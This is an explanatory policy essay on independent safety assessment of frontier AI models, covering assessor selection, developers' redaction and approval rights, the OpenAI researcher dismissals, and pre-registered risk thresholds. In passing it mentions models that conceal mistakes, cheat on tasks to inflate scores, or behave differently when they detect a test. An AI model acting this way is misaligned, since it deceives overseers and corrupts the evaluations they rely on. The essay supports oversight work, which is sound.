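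### Taking the choice away from the developer

Proposals for reform differ in who would choose the assessor and where the money would come from:

| Proposal | Who selects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The fund | Mainly developers, with some charitable money |
| Assignment by a neutral body | A university, government or civil society group | Left open |
| Common independence terms | The developer, among assessors that qualify | Any funder, if pay doesn't depend on findings |
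| Staged-release board | The board | Left open |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move each one to another developer after a set period. Rotation could stop an assessor getting too close to one company, though Gujarat's three-year limit is a reason not to rely on it.

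Under this plan a developer could no longer punish a critical assessor by hiring someone else, but it could still put pressure on the fund. If contributions were voluntary, it could stop paying after several reports it disliked. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, should bring the first contributors together, and that industry should help decide who qualifies and which methods the fund approves. Even competing developers share an interest in assessments that don't alarm the public. The Gujarat trial doesn't settle whether such a fund would work, because its pool came from money raised for the study, not from the polluters.

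Developers are partly responsible for the shortage of pooled money. Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year alongside Accenture, four times Koivula and Tlaie's highest estimate for one company. It could offer to put some of that into a shared fund. Paying Accenture directly may be reasonable as a first step, because a fund takes time to set up and needs other contributors, but that justification gets weaker each year.

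A neutral body can choose the assessor, whoever pays. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that universities, governments or civil society groups decide which researchers get access to a model, so that developers can't favour their friends. It also calls for an independent appeals process for researchers whose accounts a developer suspends. But the bodies that decide may have conflicts of interest too. A university may depend on the same developer for research grants, and a government may prefer assessors who won't embarrass a national champion.

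*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an assessor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. The paper also recommends standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a favourable assessor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and assessors. The new body would need staff who understand AI development, and many of them would come from the developers it was meant to be independent of.

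The third proposal lets developers choose their evaluators but limits whom they can choose. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), supported by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, says developers should not own or govern their evaluators, have other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings. It also says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep control of their reports, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering result.

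Accenture would almost certainly fail the rule on other business. Whether Goodfire passes would depend on what it sells to OpenAI and on what counts as "significant", which the letter doesn't define. The signatories also have an interest in the rule, because they include the heads of several assessment organisations, which would face less competition if big consulting firms were excluded. That is a reason to want someone else to enforce the rule, though it doesn't make the rule wrong.

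The letter cites AEF-1, an existing standard for individual evaluations, as one way to put such conditions into practice. Adan and colleagues explain that it covers whether an assessor had enough access, time and computing power, and whether it was free to choose its methods and present its results. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use it. Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI, which will let readers compare them with those of other studies. But a developer can satisfy every term in the standard and still choose the most lenient assessor that qualifies. AEF-1 also applies only once an assessor has been given access, so it does not cover assessors the developer never invited.

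The oldest of these ideas fits staged release best. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model. Assessors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering findings, and the board could bring in a wider range of assessors. OpenAI chose its own four partners for the staged release of GPT-2. A board might have added a group that studies whether generated propaganda changes people's minds. Evidence on that question appeared only after the release.

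A board like this needs some power over the developer. If participation is voluntary, the developer can leave when the board picks a critic the developer dislikes, or can give the board's assessors an early model and a short deadline. Board members might also become more cautious to keep the developer involved. A law could require participation, but the government would then have a say in who sat on the board. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* urges governments to consider making the audits themselves compulsory, so that developers can't limit access to assessors they favour.

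Developers could adopt one part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a fund, a board or a law. A second assessor, chosen at random from those with the right expertise, would repeat a random fifth of the first assessor's tests on the same version of the model. These checks would catch careless work and selective reporting of individual scores. They would do less to prevent lenient interpretation of those scores, particularly if the developer still decided which assessors were eligible.

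## Who decides what gets published

Suppose an assessor finds that an unreleased model conceals its mistakes in 8 per cent of long tasks. The assessor signed a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the model, so it needs the developer's permission to tell anyone. The developer reads the draft report and disputes how the assessor counted the cases. It then has "8 per cent of long tasks" changed to "some tasks", on the grounds that the figure is confidential, and asks the assessor to hold the report until after the launch. On launch day the developer publishes its own system card, where it mentions that outside testers saw occasional lapses in honesty.

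This case is invented, but real agreements give developers all of these powers in some form. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides what is relevant.

### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Assessors may use their work in non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval for each publication. The excerpts define confidential information to include what OpenAI tells the assessor, what the assessor produces and the terms of the agreement.

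The definition also covers the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI hasn't released by the time the assessor wants to publish. This makes the most serious findings the hardest to publish. An assessor has a better case for describing a minor flaw in a model that OpenAI releases anyway than a flaw so bad that OpenAI cancels the model, because the cancelled model's outputs stay confidential. So do the outputs of an early version that OpenAI retrains after a bad result. Readers may hear about the repaired model but not about what was wrong with the earlier version, or whether OpenAI's own tests had missed it.

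In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected as long as they remain secret. GPT-2 went from its smallest release to its largest in nine months, so a finding held back for two years would have come too late to inform any of those release decisions.

GPT-2's partners had more protection in one respect, because OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. The 2025 excerpts specify neither grounds for refusal nor a deadline for a decision. In the accompanying post, OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after such a review. OpenAI does let assessors publish, but we can't tell from the approved reports how many others it refused, or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal.

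### The passage METR removed

METR had to send its review of the gpt-oss study to OpenAI for approval, according to a note to readers. METR says it kept all its conclusions but made one material edit.

The edit concerned METR's main remaining complaint, that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. METR originally mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft when discussing how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the mention.

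Researchers need to be able to write rough drafts without worrying that outsiders will quote them. But comparing a draft with the final version is one of the few ways to see whether a developer changed its standards. Readers can't tell whether the missing passage described a trivial rewording or a dropped criterion.

They know about the edit only because METR disclosed it and OpenAI approved the disclosure. OpenAI also approved a count of adopted recommendations that differed from OpenAI's own, so its review did not remove every disagreement. METR disclosed more when it updated its critical review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, publishing both the original and the updated version with an appendix listing the differences.

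### The terms in late 2026

Assessors have more freedom in the embedded assessments that began in late 2026 than under the terms in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer reserve a general right to approve the reports below, but they can still keep a lot out of them.

| Assessor | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the assessor can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Non-public information | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it |
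| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declined to confirm a statement |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

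Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. METR says the company can still require redactions of any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. EconoTimes describes the right more narrowly, as covering certain sensitive findings.

Apollo Research has better protection on paper. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But a finding can be both confidential and unfavourable, and an outsider can't tell which led to the request.

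Apollo's two reports will also list the questions it couldn't assess. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is sensible, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But unless Apollo has the right to report a refusal, OpenAI could suppress an awkward fact by declining to confirm it.

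Transluce has editorial control over its report, but it can't publish results on internal-only models, and it will study at least one. If Transluce found that the released models behaved well and the internal one didn't, its public results would cover only the good behaviour. It can disclose that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but its published terms don't make clear how specific it could be about an internal model.

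The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. This could prevent harm, because the committee oversees the company and would learn of a problem that managers might prefer to play down. It does less to build public confidence, because the committee is part of the organisation being assessed and the terms don't require it to disclose the findings.

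OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication. A short delay may be harmless for research on a model that stays inside the company. In a staged release, however, it can mean that a report appears after the weights are published, too late to influence the decision to publish them. Agreements could prevent this by requiring any delay to end before the release date.

### What a notice of redaction is worth

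The earlier invented example shows why the right to describe redactions matters. Of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous. A study clears 750 and raises a concern about the other 250. Suppose the developer removes every concern before publication, and also removes genuine trade secrets from a fifth of the favourable reports.

If the assessor can't mention redactions, all 1,000 reports look favourable. Readers who know about this restriction learn nothing from the reports, and other readers will be too optimistic.

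| What the assessor may disclose | What readers see | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A favourable report on every model | 30% |
| That the developer removed something | A report with no notice | 16% |
| | A report with a notice | 51% |
| What the removal did to the conclusion | A report whose favourable conclusion stands | 16% |
| | A notice that the removed material raised a concern | 72% |

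Even a bare notice that material was removed helps, because the developer can no longer present a censored report as uncensored. But it is unfair to developers with ordinary secrets to protect. In the example, 400 reports carry a notice, and in 150 of them the removed material was harmless. If the assessor can say how the removal affected its conclusion, readers can tell harmless removals from the rest, and the developer gains nothing by hiding a concern.

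METR included such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. The statement takes one sentence and does no harm to a developer with nothing important to hide, so it would be reasonable to expect one in every commissioned study.

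Apollo Research has already used what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Readers of the final reports will therefore know to be careful with broad reassurances.

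### A conclusion without its evidence

Readers can learn from a notice what the assessor concluded, but not whether the assessor was right. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic shows how much this matters. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

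Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the rate of improvement at about 1.9 times its earlier level. Other assumptions gave anything from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had barely sped up, to 2.9, which would mean it had nearly tripled its pace. METR said most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. It settled on about two partly because of evidence that the public can't see, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much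 more than would be ideal".

About six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can't tell a rigorous assessor from a lenient one if assessors publish only verdicts. Published evidence makes it harder for a developer to get away with choosing a friendly assessor. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and notes that even the Hugging Face report left out the investigators' prompts and code.

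Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. When Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of Britain's House of Commons, requested the full report, Anthropic declined because publishing the redacted parts could help its competitors. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that this was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

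Byrne's argument is sound but incomplete. Anthropic's stated reason concerns its rivals, and a parliamentary committee is not a rival. However, every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and the committee would need technical help to understand the material. Even so, a confidential reading by people who answer to voters would be a useful check on both Anthropic and METR.

METR could also report a gap that redaction had not caused. Bot Mutiny says that, partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Stopping a check early can hide a problem as effectively as censoring a report, and it leaves no finding to redact. The right to describe an assessment's limits therefore needs to cover work that the developer stopped.

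An assessor also has to be willing to use its right to criticise redactions. METR noted that doing so could affect its future access to companies, and a smaller organisation with one client might keep quiet.

### Two versions of one report

METR's access to confidential documents also let it compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

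METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which a worried reader most needed to know about.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this unwelcome finding even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review too. This is good evidence that an assessor can disagree in public under such terms, at least when it has METR's standing.

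### When the developer's review is justified

Developers say they read reports before publication mainly to check for hazardous details, trade secrets and factual errors. Anthropic mentions the first two when it explains why it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. OpenAI mentions confidentiality and accuracy.

Hazardous details are the best reason to remove material from a published study permanently. A working recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous however long the developer waits. But if an assessor finds a way past a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the weakness and then let the assessor describe it. In both cases, the public can usually learn that the model gave dangerous help without learning how. Assessors also have reasons to be cautious. Apollo Research, for example, limits sensitive information to as few people as is practical.

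The danger of publishing a warning also depends on who has the model. If nobody outside the company can use it, a general statement that it is dangerous gives an attacker little to work with. After a developer publishes the weights, the same statement could point people towards a capability that nobody can remove. A warning about an open-weight model is therefore safest and most useful before release, which is when OpenAI's 2025 terms are strictest.

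Trade secrets justify a redaction, but rarely a permanent one. Details of how a company trained a model lose much of their value as competitors catch up, so the redaction could expire after a year unless the developer persuades a neutral reviewer to extend it. OpenAI's two-year limit follows this logic, but the exception for trade secrets undermines the limit. A result may stay secret mainly because the contract bars the assessor from publishing it.

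Safety concerns also support Anthropic's argument, since helping competitors move faster could increase the risks that its assessors study. But the same reasoning would justify withholding almost any evidence about the pace of AI research, and secrecy can also harm safety. Cotra says researchers at AI companies read their rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how those rivals handle alignment and monitoring, but often find too little detail to be useful.

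It is reasonable to let the developer check a draft for factual errors, since an outsider can easily misread an internal measurement and the developer's staff may spot the mistake in minutes. But the developer needs only a week or two to comment, and the right to publish a reply if the assessor disagrees with its comments. If it can also withhold approval, it can treat a dispute over interpretation as a factual error and block the report until the assessor gives in.

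None of these reasons justifies letting the developer approve the whole report. The developer could instead mark specific passages, give a reason for each, and let someone else settle disputes. Transluce has the right to appeal redactions to the board committee, which is better than leaving the decision to the managers whose work the report criticises, but an arbitrator from outside OpenAI would be more convincing.

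### The OpenAI dismissals

An assessor's right to publish is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to the assessor. That fear became a public issue in October 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak was the contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

OpenAI said the three people it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch and two co-authors (2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

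The researchers dispute this, saying they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni says he heard that OpenAI had lost trust in him for "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang's account instead concerns an executive's email that an IT error had left accessible. She says she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

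Koch and the co-authors, who help whistleblowers, see the dismissals as proof that companies can't police themselves, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. OpenAI has released little to support its version, but it may be unable to release more without exposing the information it says the three mishandled. A company is entitled to discipline employees who break its confidentiality rules, even if they told an assessor. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because they had been talking to outsiders.

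Whichever account is right, other employees have reason to be more careful. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who notices a problem with a model must now guess how much contact with an assessor is too much. OpenAI could reduce that doubt by giving staff written rules on what they may tell assessors, promising not to punish anyone who follows them, and letting assessors publish the rules with their reports.

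## Fixing the plan and the thresholds in advance

A developer can publish every number from a study and still choose the main result after seeing them all. If a study uses five measures that err independently, and each misses 40 per cent of dangerous models, as in the earlier invented example, at least one measure will look reassuring for 92 per cent of dangerous models. The developer can then call that measure the main result without misstating anything.

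Pre-registration makes this harder. Before anyone knows the results, the researchers put their question, method, measures and decision rule in a dated record that they can't quietly edit. If they never publish, the record shows that a study is missing. If they replace a measure that came out badly, readers can see which one they had promised. Readers can also see the original threshold if a developer says that a score above 60 would be worrying, gets 64 and then decides that the line should have been 70.

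### The evidence from drug trials

Researchers have measured all but the last of these faults in medicine. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, then looked for the same trials in medical journals.

| The FDA's view of the result | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
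|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51 per cent had. The published trials also made the drugs look 32 per cent more effective than the full set did. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held results back or journals had rejected them. The FDA knew about all 74 trials, but that didn't help doctors who relied on the journals.

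The United States created a public register of clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, under a 1997 law. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large heart trials funded by a US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found that the treatment worked on the main measure, compared with only two of the 25 published later. None of the earlier trials was registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

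Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than their declared main one. If the researchers had not declared a main measure, they might have presented those findings as successes, and the later trials would have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that they can't show registration caused the change, because ordinary heart care had also improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. In their data, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so some researchers may also have registered well after they had begun.

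Registration also works only if someone checks the published report against the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each report with its earlier protocol or register entry. Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies. The trial researchers had correctly reported 76 per cent of their planned main measures and 55 per cent of the secondary ones, and had added 365 new measures without saying so.

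All five journals had endorsed a standard that allows such changes if the authors declare them. Goldacre and colleagues sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, but the journals published only 23, and two journals rejected every letter. The registers had made the switches visible, but journal editors often chose not to correct them.

Even perfect checking wouldn't stop a sponsor from registering a trial designed to favour its drug and then following the plan exactly.

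### OpenAI's private thresholds

When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study in 2025, it asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it uses "a holistic process" based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published the study. METR reports that OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure it had followed.

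Private thresholds can still constrain a company. A manager who wants to raise the limit has to justify changing a dated document, and colleagues will know. But outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to the limit, or whether OpenAI changed it. OpenAI's two answers also leave it unclear what a threshold does. If the final decision is holistic, a model could cross a threshold and still not be rated High.

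Ideally, METR would have a developer publish defined thresholds and keep them the same from one release to the next. It recognises that this is difficult when the developer adds new tests. As a fallback, it suggests that the developer update the thresholds regularly but show the concrete figures to the public or to outside reviewers before running any evaluation that uses them.

OpenAI could easily have followed the fallback. It added TroubleshootingBench to its biology tests after the outside review, but METR had already signed a non-disclosure agreement, so before running the test OpenAI could have told METR what score would count towards High.

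Other developers were no clearer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). Under that standard, a report should state what results would show its conclusions about the model's capabilities to be wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions in advance. None of the three reports stated such results concretely. All three came out before the standard did, so the developers weren't ignoring it.

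Reed and colleagues also show that a test's format can affect whether a new model appears better than its predecessor. On a virology test in which models pick one correct answer, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. When SecureBio, which helped create the test, ran a harder version that requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not switched measures. But a developer that had tried both versions could have published whichever result it preferred.

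### Risk studies registered in advance

Some researchers have registered AI risk studies. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran one of the most ambitious, to test whether AI helps novices do laboratory work that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks using harmless materials for tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off.

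The registered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, as did five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, and the difference was significant.

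Registration determined which result came first, and the paper reports both. Without registration, a researcher could have led with the cell result to get an alarming headline or left it out to get a reassuring one.

The researchers changed the plan several times and disclosed the changes. After the trial, they cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants too little material. They didn't yet know who had used AI, so they couldn't have picked the new figure to favour one group. They also replaced the planned statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes.

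Registration could not make up for the trial's low success rate. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 6 per cent of participants did. With so few successes, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

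The money came from the Frontier Model Forum (the developers' industry body), the grant-maker Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues write that funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

The team registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website for dated study plans, before participants started work. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before learning who was in which group. These records are especially useful because the trial had industry funding, and readers can use them to check that nobody changed the main measure after seeing which group did better.

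However, the plan didn't bind any developer. Hong and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on how much help to novices would be meaningful. In a post on lessons from the trial, one of its senior authors urges companies to think ahead about which results would make them introduce safeguards (METR, 2026).

Registering a plan publicly lets readers see where a study departed from it. *IatroBench* (2026), a study of AI models that leave out important medical information, registered its plan on OSF, a public research archive, before collecting its main data. The plan excluded data from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores in one part of the analysis came from a pilot. The study also skipped a planned check on its scoring. The paper lists both departures, so readers can decide how much to discount that part of the study.

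### A limit for GPT-2

Neither trial was a test that a particular model had to pass before release. GPT-2 provides a simple example of how such a test could work. In the Cornell survey, credibility rose by 0.65 points from the May model to the August model, and by 0.19 points from the August model to the largest. OpenAI called the last increase low, but neither its August post nor its November post gave a limit for an acceptable increase.

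Suppose OpenAI had set a limit before the survey. Several rules would have been reasonable, and they lead to different decisions:

| Rule for releasing the 1.5 billion parameter model | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| It scores no more than 0.5 above the previous model | 0.19 | Release |
| It scores no more than 0.1 above the previous model | 0.19 | Hold |
| It scores no more than 0.5 above the May model | 0.84 | Hold |
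| The true gain over the previous model is unlikely to exceed 0.5 | Could be 0.58 | Hold |

The last row allows for chance. With 200 readers per model, and assuming individual scores typically differed from the average by about two points, the 95 per cent range for the gain runs from about –0.2 to 0.58. OpenAI would have needed roughly 320 readers per model to bring the top of that range down to 0.5, if the measured gain stayed the same. A "hold" decision could therefore have meant a larger survey and a delay of a few weeks.

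The row that uses the May model has a fixed baseline, so it avoids the problem of shifting comparisons described earlier. The developer may still need to change that baseline if competitors release a stronger model.

The survey doesn't show which rule was right, because that depends on how much harm a point of credibility does, which nobody knew. But a developer that picks its rule in November, after seeing the scores, can nearly always find one that permits the release. If it had picked in August, it would have had to defend its choice without knowing whom the rule would favour.

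### What to register between two releases

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov has to give a trial's purpose, design and planned measures, among other things. A study that will inform a release needs more, because readers also want to know what the developer will do with the answer. The registration should include:

1. **The decision.** Which model might be released, in what form, and what claim the study is supposed to support.
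2. **The models.** The exact version under test, the models for comparison, and a rule for adding any that appear midway. For gpt-oss, this would have covered Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2.
3. **The main measure and how to score it.** This includes what to do about refusals and cheating. OpenAI cites a METR test in which GPT-5.4 seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but only about 6 once METR stopped counting successes the model had got by cheating.
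4. **The minimum effort.** The tools, training and computing budget. In one test of hacking skill by the UK's AI Security Institute, a tenfold larger budget improved performance by up to 59 per cent.
5. **The size of the study**, and the smallest danger it could reliably detect.
6. **The decision rule.** What the developer will do if the result is good, bad or unclear.
7. **Changes and publication.** Who must approve a change to the plan, and when the results will appear, including if the developer cancels the release.

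The size of the study deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a developer can calculate beforehand how much a test that finds no harmful answers would prove. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose a test uses 520 prompts, and a dangerous model would give a harmful answer once in 100 prompts while an acceptable model would do so once in 200. If the test finds no harmful answers, a reader who initially thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the model was dangerous should lower that estimate to about 3 per cent. If the rates are instead once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the reader should lower it only to about 25 per cent.

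In the second case the developer would need about 4,600 prompts to cut the odds of danger tenfold. If it registers a test of only 520 prompts, readers will know before the results arrive that a pass would be only weak evidence of safety. Kaur's formula assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test, so it probably overstates the evidence that real tests provide.

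### Fast releases and open-ended testing

One objection is that models change too quickly for registration. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. Four leading models came out during the trial.

Researchers can register a plan even before the model they will study exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers develop their method on current models, register it along with criteria for which future models qualify, and then run it on the first qualifying model released. Because that model doesn't exist when they register the method, they can't adjust the method to get the answer they want from it.

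The researchers tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer, including spotting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by humans. They tried 11 ways of instructing the models and noted which produced a false finding. In about 73 per cent of cases, instructions that produced a false finding on one model did not produce it on the next. They then registered the experiment themselves. Six of the seven setups that had misled them with the previous model did not do so with the next.

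Those tasks used AI models as research tools, and tests of dangerous capability might give different results. Either way, the timing of registration matters, because once researchers can use a model, they can try 20 versions of a test and register the one they like. An outside assessor can avoid this by registering before it gets access. The developer's own staff work with the model throughout its training, so they would have to register even earlier or list the tests they have already run.

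Long human trials need a different solution. METR suggests running them perhaps twice a year on several models at once and using the results to check the quicker tests developers run on each new model. Adding a model to a trial costs little once researchers have recruited the participants. But METR says this works only if developers can reverse a release, for example by tightening a hosted model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem.

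A developer can't do that with open weights. It could wait for the next trial, or register a limit on how far a new model may outscore the models in the last trial on an agreed set of quick tests. Six months is a long wait for a company with competitors, so most developers would probably choose the limit. That makes it important for outsiders to see the limit before the developer tests the model.

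People who search for dangerous capabilities also object that they can't plan their work in advance, because they try something, see what the model does and follow it up. A rigid plan could stop them from trying the attack that works.

Registration needn't restrict the search, because it should limit claims of safety more than claims of danger. If an assessor gets a model to produce a working attack by a method nobody planned, the attack still works, whereas a finding of "no danger" depends on how hard the assessor looked. The plan should therefore set a minimum effort and leave the assessor free to do more. The assessor could also explore on one set of tasks, write down the best method, and run it on a second, untouched set to get the score that counts towards the threshold.

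For the same reason, a rule that downgrades a study's claims when its plan changes shouldn't apply to warnings. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of registered studies of a language model, follows a rule that any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only". The rule is admirably strict, but in a risk study it would let a minor technical change weaken a serious finding.

### Sealed plans and a public register

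Some plans are dangerous to publish. A detailed plan for a biology study might reveal which laboratory steps are hardest and how to get a model to help with them. It might also reveal the test questions, which could then end up in a model's training data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of their public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. Developers could do the same with study plans.

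A developer can also fix a plan in advance without handing it to anyone. It runs the file through a standard program that produces a short code, called a hash, and publishes the code with a date. Changing a single comma would produce a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the plan. When the developer reveals the file, anyone can run the program again and confirm that the file hasn't changed. If the file is very short, such as a single threshold, the developer needs to add some random text before running the program so that outsiders can't find the contents by guessing.

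Researchers already do similar things with AI tests. *What Does a Harness Repair?* lists hashes for its files. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) fixed its predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a dated file before collecting any data. The researchers left the original file in place even if they later found a flaw, and kept it in a system that records every edit. This protects well against careless changes but less well against a determined developer, because the owner of such a system can usually rewrite its history before anyone else has a copy.

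OpenAI could have used a sealed deposit for its biology thresholds by publishing a hash of the file containing them before testing gpt-oss and showing METR the file afterwards. METR could then have confirmed that the thresholds hadn't changed without revealing them.

However, a developer could seal ten plans with ten different thresholds and open only the one its model passed. To prevent this, an independent body needs to hold the sealed plans, publish how many each developer has deposited, and set a date by which each plan must be opened, at least to a reviewer.

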